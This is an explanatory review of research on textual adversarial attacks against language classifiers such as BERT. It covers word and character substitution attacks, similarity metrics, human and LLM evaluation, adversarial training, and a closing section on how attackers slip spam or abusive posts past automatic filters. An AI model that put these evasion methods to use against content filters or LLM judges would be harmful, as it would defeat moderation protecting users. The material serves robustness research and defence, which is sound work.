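# Do textual adversarial examples need to be high quality? Semantic similarity and small perturbations in security attacks and in adversarial training

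## What is a high-quality adversarial text, and why is it disputed?

A textual adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that a language classifier mislabels it, even though the classifier labeled the original correctly. Language classifiers filter spam, flag abusive comments, and label reviews as positive or negative. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. They build adversarial examples both to learn how easily someone could evade a deployed classifier and to train a more robust one.

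Most researchers in this field prefer adversarial examples that change few words of the original and keep its meaning, and often they want good grammar too. They call these examples "high-quality". Researchers disagree about whether closeness to the original matters for attacking deployed filters, for training, for both or for neither, partly because "quality" covers several properties and a text can have some of them without the others.

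Most of the controlled experiments on this question date from 2020 to 2024. The model attacked was usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a model of similar size. The common version of BERT has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

### One sentence, two kinds of attack

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, illustrated their method with the film review "this film has a special place in my heart". One change swaps two letters to turn "heart" into "herat". A person can still read the sentence easily, but a classifier with a fixed vocabulary may have no entry for "herat". It then treats the word as unknown and loses any evidence that "heart" supplied. If its prediction changes from positive to negative as a result, the misspelled sentence is an adversarial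 example. Attacks that alter letters or spacing are called character-level attacks.

Word-level attacks swap whole words. In the same sentence, such an attack might replace "heart" with "soul". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example, which starts with a complaint that a film's characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's prediction.

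Jin and colleagues also gave the definition that much of the field works with. Write *x* for the original text, *x′* for the altered one and *f* for the victim model. A valid adversarial example has to satisfy

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

where sim is some measure of similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the researcher will accept. The first condition means that the attack worked. The second stops the exercise from becoming trivial, since otherwise an attacker could replace a good review with a bad one and claim a success when the classifier noticed. The dispute over quality is about this second condition: what sim should measure, how high ε should be, and whether an attacker or a trainer needs the condition in its usual form at all.

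The standard score for an attack is its success rate, the share of attempted inputs for which it changes the model's answer. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The attack skipped 43 reviews that the model already misclassified and succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5% (29 of 200).

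### Why text has no invisible change

The closeness requirement came from image research. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a small, well-chosen change to an image's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known example, the classifier labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon", while a person still sees the same panda. Pixel values are numbers on a nearly continuous scale, so researchers can limit how much each pixel changes, and if the limit is small enough, nobody can see the difference. The requirement that a person should not notice the change is called imperceptibility.

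Text offers no such small steps. Nothing lies halfway between "heart" and "soul", and even a one-letter edit sits on the page for anyone to see. As TextAttack's page puts it, two sequences of text cannot be truly indistinguishable without being the same. (Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code, allows an exception: some characters with different codes look identical on screen.)

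Unlike a faint change to an image, a small change to text can also alter its meaning. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) set out four criteria for a good adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads fluently, and keeps its original label. Images that resemble the original meet the last two almost automatically, because a picture that looks like the original panda is still a readable picture of a panda. In a sentence, inserting one "not" can reverse the meaning even though every other word stays the same.

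Researchers therefore replaced invisibility with two looser criteria. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, usually by changing a few characters in a way that could pass for a typo. Others aim for similar meaning, so that the altered text is in effect a paraphrase. Both kinds of similarity have to be checked, and asking people is slow and expensive. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives that expense as the reason researchers use automatic proxies instead of human judgement.

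### How researchers measure closeness

The simplest proxy is the perturbation rate, which is the number of changed words divided by the total number of words. The "My herat" example changes one of nine words (11%), and the attack on the complaint about the film's characters changes three of twelve (25%).

Edit distance counts changes to characters. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Changing "heart" to "herat" takes two edits, although some variants count a swap of neighbouring letters as one.

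Semantic similarity is meant to capture meaning. A neural network called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *p* and *q*:

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Most of the papers discussed here use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

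Two further measures concern the altered text on its own. Perplexity is a gauge of how poorly a language model predicts the text, word by word:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 250 means that the language model's word predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 250 equally likely words. Lower values suggest more fluent writing. Grammar-error counts come from automatic checkers. For example, *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than an earlier attack and presents this as an advantage, along with its lower perturbation rate.

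Three one-word changes to the film review show how differently these measures behave.

| Altered sentence | Perturbation rate | Edit distance | What a reader makes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| this film has a special place in my **herat** | 11% | 2 | same meaning, obvious typo |
| this film has a special place in my **soul** | 11% | 5 | nearly the same meaning |
| this film has **no** special place in my heart | 11% | 2 | opposite meaning |

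The perturbation rate is the same for all three, and the reversal is as close to the original in edit distance as the typo is. A classifier that called the third sentence negative would be right. A good sentence encoder should separate the second from the third, but that depends on the encoder. Xu and colleagues left label preservation out of their automatic metrics because they considered it inherently a human judgement.

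Three properties in this debate require human judgment. Validity is whether people still give the altered text the original's label, or still see the original's harmful meaning in it. Naturalness is whether people think the text is ordinary human writing. Suspiciousness is how strongly a reader who sees only the altered text believes that someone tampered with it. The "herat" sentence is valid but slightly unnatural, and a reader might blame the error on careless typing rather than tampering.

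Text length also affects the scores. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, their examples changed 6.1% of the words in film reviews averaging 215 words, with a similarity of 0.86. In news items averaging 43 words, they changed 22% of the words, with a similarity of 0.57. Across their text-classification experiments, the perturbation rate accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity, so the two main measures of quality were nearly equivalent when averaged. Neither is a reliable guide to the quality of a single sentence, however, as the "no" example shows.

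### The attacks that recur in this literature

Five attacks are often used as benchmarks. All of them prioritize the words that most affect the victim model's prediction, and they differ mainly in what they replace those words with.

- **DeepWordBug**, from Gao and colleagues, misspells the important words while keeping edit distance low.
- **PWWS**, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and favours swaps that move the victim's probabilities furthest.
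- **TextFooler**, from Jin and colleagues, picks near-synonyms by the distance between word embeddings and discards those that change the part of speech or push sentence similarity below a threshold.
- **BERT-Attack**, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, has BERT itself propose substitutes that suit the surrounding sentence.
- **BAE**, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, blanks out a word or opens a gap beside it and lets BERT fill the space, so it can insert words as well as replace them.

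The last two came out of dissatisfaction with synonym lists. Garg and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a list may offer "broke" for "poor" in "the restaurant service was poor", where "terrible" would fit. A language model that fills blanks chooses words that fit the context, but they may not preserve the meaning. Given "the food was good", it may well propose "bad", which is fluent and grammatical but reverses the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore applied a similarity threshold of 0.8 to BERT's suggestions.

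Each paper introducing a new attack reported its gains on the same measures. On Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words and left accuracy at 6.6%. Similarity to the original text was only slightly higher for BERT-Attack, at 0.77 compared with 0.74 for TextFooler. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which is about fooling sentiment classifiers for Twitter posts, still discusses BAE and BERT-Attack as prior work.

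### Quality as the goal itself

In the definition from Jin and colleagues, similarity is a hurdle. An altered text has to clear ε, and after that what counts is whether the victim gets it wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, turned this around:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here an adversarial text must make the victim model give a wrong answer, and the attack tries to maximise the text's similarity to the original. Liu and colleagues use "HQ" to mean "high quality", which they define as high semantic similarity and a low perturbation rate, achieved with a limited number of queries to the victim model.

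HQA-Attack works with decision-only access, in which the attacker sees the model's predicted label but not its confidence scores or parameters. The five attacks above all rely on confidence scores. HQA-Attack starts from a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, then moves it back towards the original for as long as the model still misclassifies it. Against an older type of neural network, the starting texts for long film reviews had 31% of their words changed and a similarity of 0.35 to the originals. The final texts had 3.3% of their words changed and a similarity of 0.93.

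Liu and colleagues compared the method with three earlier decision-only attacks, allowing each 1,000 queries per text. The results for attacks on BERT were as follows.

| Attack | News items: similarity | News items: words changed | Film reviews: similarity | Film reviews: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLGA | 0.605 | 17.8% | 0.832 | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.632 | 15.8% | 0.847 | 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 0.626 | 16.1% | 0.840 | 5.0% |
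| HQA-Attack | 0.738 | 11.0% | 0.892 | 3.6% |

The table omits attack success and compares only quality because all four methods succeed equally often on each dataset. They share the same random starting step, and that step alone determines the victim model's accuracy under attack, which is 2.8% on the news items and 0.1% on the film reviews.

The extra similarity came with a modest gain in validity. When Liu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label adversarial versions of 50 long film reviews, the volunteers gave the correct label 88.6% of the time for HQA-Attack and between 84.4% and 85.4% of the time for the other attacks. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show whether someone trying to get a message past a filter would have cared about the difference.

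### Training on adversarial examples

The other use for these texts is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Its full version, which Madry and colleagues developed for images, is a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

For a text *x* with correct label *y*, the inner part searches the set *S(x)* of permitted alterations for the one that gives the largest loss *L*, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that worst-case loss small on average over the training data *D*. These adjustments change the model's weak points, so the search has to be repeated.

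In the formula, quality requirements determine which texts belong to *S(x)*. A strict similarity threshold makes the set small, so the model trains on near-paraphrases. A loose threshold also admits misspellings, clumsy substitutions and perhaps texts whose label is no longer *y*.

For text, the inner search takes many model queries. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries on average to attack BERT on one full-length film review, and the usual training set for that task holds 25,000 reviews. At that rate, generating fresh examples for a single pass through the data would take about 28 million queries. To reduce computation, many researchers instead run the attack once, add the resulting examples to the training data and train on the enlarged set.

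In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on its own training data, added the successful adversarial examples to that data, and retrained the model from scratch. When they attacked the retrained model on short film reviews, its accuracy was 18.7%, up from 11.5% before retraining, and the attack had to change 21% of the words instead of 16.7%. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. Retraining helped, but the model still failed on most of the attacked texts.

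Two outcomes matter in experiments of this kind, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) and robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial inputs). A gain in robust accuracy can be limited to the kinds of adversarial examples used in training. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a reading-comprehension system that learned to resist the adversarial examples in its training data but remained vulnerable to other kinds.

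### Two opposite answers

Early researchers tended to want all adversarial texts to be high quality. Ren and colleagues wanted attacks to avoid misspellings because a spell check in front of the classifier could easily remove them. Jin and colleagues began their paper by saying that "high-quality adversaries" in the training data can make models more robust.

Zhang and colleagues argued that crude adversarial examples are acceptable only when the purpose is to strengthen the model. They considered crude alterations unlikely to succeed against a real system, because readers and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words and broken syntax. A practical attack, in their view, needs changes that people do not notice and that preserve grammar and meaning.

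Three years later, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued nearly the opposite in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They said that keeping changes small matters when the examples are used for training, but that an attacker should put conveying the message efficiently ahead of subtlety. They acknowledged that spam and fake news may work better when they read naturally.

The two groups imagined different obstacles for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues had in mind a person or grammar checker that would catch a crude adversarial text, while Chen and colleagues had in mind an automatic filter that gives only a verdict. Specifying the situation might resolve that part of the disagreement. The part about training is harder to resolve, because both groups made a claim about the same procedure and neither backed it with an experiment that varied the quality of the training examples.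 Zhang and colleagues gave their claim one sentence in a closing discussion, and Chen and colleagues wrote only that "we may aim for high-quality samples".

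## Do the usual similarity scores measure what people mean by quality?

People reject many adversarial texts that get good automatic scores, so whether attackers or trainers need high-quality examples depends partly on who judges the quality. Researchers still use these scores. For example, *RL-ATTACK* (November 2026) measures quality by Universal Sentence Encoder similarity and the percentage of words changed.

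### What people made of the early attacks

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four constraints that an adversarial text might have to meet. For each, it gives an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks that constraint.

- **Semantics:** the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
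- **Grammaticality:** the changes add no errors. "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- **Overlap:** the text shares most of its characters with the original. Heavy misspelling breaks it.
- **Non-suspicion:** the text looks untouched. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks it, because Shakespeare never used the word "gonna".

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues noted that someone slipping a plagiarized paper past a checker needs good grammar, while someone distributing pirated PDFs doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know the file has changed and don't care.

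They then tested TextFooler and an older synonym-swapping attack, GeneticAttack, both of which aimed to satisfy all four constraints. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate each one from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the threshold of 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

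An automatic grammar checker, LanguageTool, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make. "A" or "an" before a plural noun, for instance, appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. Workers who saw a mix of original and altered film-review sentences could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (A later survey of 378 readers, covered below, looked at suspicion more closely.)

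Morris and colleagues attributed the more favorable results of earlier surveys to the wording of the questions. Workers who rate how "similar" two texts are tend to give high scores to any pair that shares most of its words. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran into a related problem in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. In a trial run, many of their workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence, so the researchers added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the context.

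### Stricter thresholds and far fewer successes

Morris and colleagues next asked people to judge pairs of words and pairs of passages at different similarity levels, and set thresholds at the levels where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The minimum cosine similarity was 0.90 for words, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler, and 0.98 for sentences. The sentence threshold is based on a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so it isn't comparable with the Universal Sentence Encoder scores that most papers report.

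TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these thresholds and the grammar checker added. The ratings rose to about 4, but most of its attacks failed.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

On two further datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, success fell by 80 and 87 points. The word threshold caused most of the drop. When the researchers removed it and kept the other two requirements, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%. So the attack had depended on using replacement words that were not close in meaning, and hardly at all on bad grammar.

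This is good evidence that TextFooler's reported success rates came from loose constraints, but weaker evidence that few valid attacks exist. Hauser and colleagues objected that the new thresholds also reject swaps that people accept. In their data, the chance that people would accept a swap rose steadily with word and sentence similarity, but they also accepted some swaps with much lower scores. So the scores carry information about meaning, but no cut-off cleanly separates good swaps from bad ones.

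An attack's success can depend heavily on how it applies a similarity threshold. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text could drift far from the original in small steps that each passed the check. When they kept the same threshold but always compared with the original, the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

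### What if every swap has to be right?

In their main study, Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 individual word swaps from each of four attacks. Workers saw each swap in context, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning of the text fragment. A swap counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Acceptable swaps | Estimated share of valid attacks |
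|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole texts to get it. Hauser and colleagues calculated it from the ratings of single swaps, on the rule that an attack is valid only if every one of its swaps is acceptable:

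$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

Here *q* is the share of swaps that people accept, *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that change exactly *i* words, and *N* is the largest number of changes allowed. For TextFooler, *q* is 0.24, so an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, about 6% (0.24²) if it changes two, and about 1.4% (0.24³) if it changes three. Attacks that change three or more words can therefore add at most 1.4 percentage points to the total, so most of TextFooler's 4% must come from attacks that change only one or two.

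Multiplying in this way assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledged that they aren't. They argued that this makes their estimate too high. Three of the four attacks choose the last swap to keep sentence similarity as high as possible, so the earlier swaps are probably worse than average, and uneven rates lower the product. For example, rates of 40% and 8% multiply to about 3%, while two rates of 24%, their average, multiply to about 6%. They also assumed that people who see several changes at once are less likely to say that the meaning survived.

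The true figure could also be several times higher than 4%, because acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts. Some sentences offer plenty of good synonyms and others offer none. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only acceptable swaps and the rest none, so 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. But even then, if attacks all changed the same number of words, three-quarters of TextFooler's successes would be invalid.

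Requiring every swap to pass is more questionable. Morris and colleagues give the example of a film review in which TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". Most people would reject that swap but still know what the critic thought of the film.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five fluent English speakers compare complete originals with TextFooler's altered versions. The annotators accepted 43% of the successful attacks on short film reviews, which lowered the attack's success rate from 96.4% to 41.5%. They accepted 39% for hate-speech tweets, 27% for offensive tweets and only 8% for Yelp reviews. The instructions probably raised these acceptance rates, since they asked whether the texts had "similar meaning" and told annotators to ignore typos and bad grammar. Hauser and colleagues' estimate therefore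 looks much too harsh for short texts, but not far off for Yelp reviews, where TextFooler changes many more words.

Rating whole texts instead of individual word swaps can reverse the ranking of attacks. BAE had the worst swaps in Hauser and colleagues' study. But when Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, asked three English teachers to rate complete news titles from 1 to 5 for preserved meaning, BAE averaged 3.02, TextFooler 1.88 and PWWS 1.85. BAE probably scored higher because it changes fewer words. If only 3% of its swaps are acceptable and about 1% of its attacks are valid, roughly a third of its successful attacks must have changed a single word. The same calculation gives at most about a sixth for TextFooler. BAE also seldom succeeds, because it sets a high threshold for sentence similarity. Its success rate on news items is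 14%, compared with 85% for TextFooler.

### Why antonyms score as similar

Herel and colleagues show that a similarity score can be slightly higher for a word swap that reverses a sentence's meaning than for one that keeps its sentiment. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty", which is odd but still praise, gives 0.89.

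Much of an encoder's training consists of predicting words or sentences from the surrounding text, so it learns to assign similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses the underlying idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, to explain why contradictory sentences often have high cosine similarity. "Good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences, so training does little to separate their embeddings. When one replaces the other, the rest of the sentence stays the same, which raises the score further.

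Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested similarity scores by filling the positions that the TextFooler attack had changed in news items with different kinds of words. Scores for antonyms fell at almost the same rate as scores for synonyms. Even when up to ten of those positions held random common words, average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. Attacks often set their similarity thresholds at 0.85 or lower, so many nonsensical replacements pass.

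Antonyms are the most striking failure but not the most common one. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS and found that only 20.2% used a synonym for the word's sense in that sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym for some other sense, as if "I highly recommend it" became "I highly urge it". BERT's suggestions were worse by this test. On average, fewer than one of its top 30 candidates for a blanked-out word was a synonym in any sense, and antonyms were even rarer. Nearly all the rest were words that WordNet does not link to the original. Chiang and Lee considered most of these unrelated, but they did not ask people to check, and some may have been reasonable in context.

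Word embeddings can be adjusted to handle antonyms. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee tested how well a similarity threshold on these embeddings separates correct synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A higher threshold therefore tends to keep wrong verb endings and discard real synonyms.

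Morris and colleagues reported that TFAdjusted's examples contained no new grammatical errors, but they checked this only with LanguageTool, which misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. The evidence that TFAdjusted better preserves meaning is stronger because it comes from human ratings.

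Better encoders help. Herel and colleagues built one by averaging the embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labeled data. It scored the sentences with "good" and "bad" at 0.63, and those with "good" and "tasty" at 0.95. When they used it in TextFooler, annotators accepted 42% of its successful attacks on Yelp, up from 8%. However, one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews, which gave the encoder an advantage on these tasks.

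General-purpose encoders have also improved since the Universal Sentence Encoder came out in 2018. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that older encoders averaged 33.3% on a benchmark of negations and antonyms, the same as guessing, while newer ones averaged 58.6%. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found many newer models moderately robust to reversals of meaning, though they still often failed on antonyms and negation.

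### Fooling the similarity model instead

An attack makes these errors more frequent because it searches for texts that both change the victim's answer and score high on similarity. An easy way to meet both conditions is to make a change that reverses the meaning but that the similarity model doesn't detect. The victim then changes its answer because the correct answer has changed.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) named these cases. In a first-order adversarial example, the altered text keeps its meaning and the victim model gets it wrong. In a second-order one, the similarity model wrongly gives a high score to a text whose meaning has changed. In the paper's illustration, the victim model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", it correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changes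 the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the victim model correctly predicts that this contradicts the first. The Universal Sentence Encoder scores the similarity between the original and altered sentences at 0.93, so a standard attack would count the victim model's correct prediction as a failure.

To find out how easy such examples are to produce, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. He replaced at least three words in a text with antonyms and searched for versions that still scored above the threshold. For comparison, he ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using the same similarity models to check the altered texts. At any given threshold, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be first-order.

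That inference is weak. Morris counted every success of the synonym attack as first-order without a human check, and the synonyms came from WordNet, the same source as the PWWS swaps that so often had the wrong sense. The antonym attack was also harder, since it needed at least three words with suitable antonyms. The experiment shows that a search can find second-order examples, but not what share of published successes they make up.

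Morris found that BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, was better than the Universal Sentence Encoder at telling real paraphrases from false ones with nearly the same words. But it was worse as a check on attacks for all nine classifiers. A measure that works well on a fixed set of sentence pairs may still fail when an attack searches for texts it misjudges.

Automatic scores and human judgments differed widely in a recent competition result. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reported that its attack did well on automatic measures. But human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the samples targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have pushed the attack towards more drastic changes.

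### Optimizing the scores directly

A score is most likely to stop tracking quality when an attack tries to maximize it, as HQA-Attack does with similarity. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) presents another decision-only attack of this kind. Its search favours texts that do well on a weighted mix of four measures: semantic similarity, perturbation rate, grammatical errors and perplexity. The paper then compares the attack with its rivals on the same four measures, and it beats the other decision-only attacks.

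Guo and colleagues also evaluated the altered texts with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose judgments the search had not optimized for. They asked it to label each text, and recorded how often it gave the original label and how often it reported that it had "fully understood" the text. The results below are for LBA's attacks on BERT under the lowest query limit.

| Dataset | Similarity | Words changed | Original label kept | Fully understood |
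|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.85 | 14% | 66% | 38% |
| News items | 0.85 | 14% | 87% | 16% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.93 | 8% | 95% | 32% |
| Long film reviews | 0.97 | 4% | 92% | 68% |

The short film reviews and the news items get equally good automatic scores. But GPT-4o gave the original label far more often for the news items, even though it fully understood them less than half as often as the reviews. This makes sense because a garbled story about football is still recognizably about sports, while one wrong adjective can reverse the verdict of a one-sentence film review.

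In some cases, large gains on the automatic scores also did little to preserve the original label. On short film reviews, the rival attack TextHoaxer changed 22% of the words and LBA changed 14%, but GPT-4o gave the original label 66% of the time for both. On Yelp, the oldest of the rival attacks changed 34% of the words and had a similarity of only 0.69, yet GPT-4o gave the original label for 93% of its texts. Texts with better scores were easier to read, however. GPT-4o fully understood 16% of that attack's Yelp texts, compared with 32% of LBA's.

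The results with human labels were similar. Ten volunteers labeled 50 altered texts per attack from each of two datasets, and this time the attacks were allowed more queries. The volunteers correctly labeled 70.4% of the short film reviews altered by LBA and 90.6% of the long ones, compared with 67.5% and 88.6% for the best rival on each dataset. A label test can't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that LBA preserves the original semantics. If an attack changed a review that praises the acting into one that praises the music, the label would still be "positive". The figure for short reviews also isn't high, since guessing between positive and negative would give 50%.

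### Are language models better judges?

A large language model can read both texts and answer the same questions as human raters, which an embedding score cannot do. In the first test of this on adversarial texts, in early 2023, Chiang and Lee gave ChatGPT the same questions as three English teachers. ChatGPT's scores for meaning were higher, averaging 2.06 for TextFooler, 2.49 for PWWS and 3.71 for BAE, compared with the teachers' 1.88, 1.85 and 3.02. Both rated BAE well above the other two. ChatGPT also rated PWWS above TextFooler, as did two of the three teachers, though the teachers' overall averages for these attacks were almost equal. ChatGPT's scores are therefore usable for ranking attacks, but less so for deciding what share of texts meets a fixed threshold.

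Newer judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one annotator, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2025, so stronger models may well do better, but disagreement between the annotators limits how much improvement this test could show.

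The harder problem, which Morris described for encoders, is that an attack may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes if it keeps searching until a text passes. Some attacks now use a language model as the judge during the search. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), the model scores similarity from 1 to 10 and the attack has to reach a threshold, and a higher threshold makes success harder. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) cites several studies in which subtle changes to a text manipulated a language model's verdict. *SPARTA* (2025) calls the reliability of such scoring an open question and combines it with an embedding threshold. This makes the check harder to fool, but the attack can still search for texts that pass both parts. Agreement figures like those for Gemini are most informative when the judge scores the texts only after the search has finished. A sample of human ratings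 can then show whether the judge was too lenient.

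## Does an attacker need subtle changes to get past an automatic filter?

All the similarity scores above compare an altered text with its original. But a spammer writing a new advertisement has no original, and someone posting an insult has little reason to stay close to their first draft. Whether subtle changes help an attacker depends on what the text has to achieve and who or what might stop it.

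### What limits a real attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this problem for adversarial examples in general, mainly with images in mind, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They counted well over fifty papers on defenses that assumed the attacker receives a random input from a dataset and may change it only slightly. To find out whether any real attacker faces these restrictions, they sorted attackers into five classes by what each is free to submit.

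| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that a person would take for a real input | getting a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
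| Content-constrained input | anything that delivers the intended content | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Viewers of the illegal boxing stream know it is a copy and tolerate odd cropping or a wide border, so the attacker can make large, obvious changes. The spammer has even more freedom because, as long as the email delivers its advertisement, the spammer can write it from scratch and try a completely different wording if the first one fails.

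An attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues used the term "test set attack" for submitting unmodified inputs and relying on the classifier's ordinary error rate. A spammer who sends a million emails through a filter that misses 1% of spam reaches 10,000 inboxes.

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety can be useful, since a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can still use an obvious one. The group traced the focus on small changes partly to convenience. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier helped set up small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other attacks, but by 2018 they did not seem to.

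### The case for putting the message first

Chen and colleagues applied similar reasoning to text. Their typical attacker wants to post a message that gets past a site's automatic filter and is still offensive. They argued that most earlier attacks were a poor model of how this person would act.

A filter's users can see only whether a post went through. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted security researchers to assume that an attacker sees only the filter's decisions, although most published attacks need more access than that.

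They also saw no reason for the changes to be imperceptible. The filter receives only the altered text, so it can't compare it with the original. As long as the harmful content remains, the attacker can change the text as much as they like.

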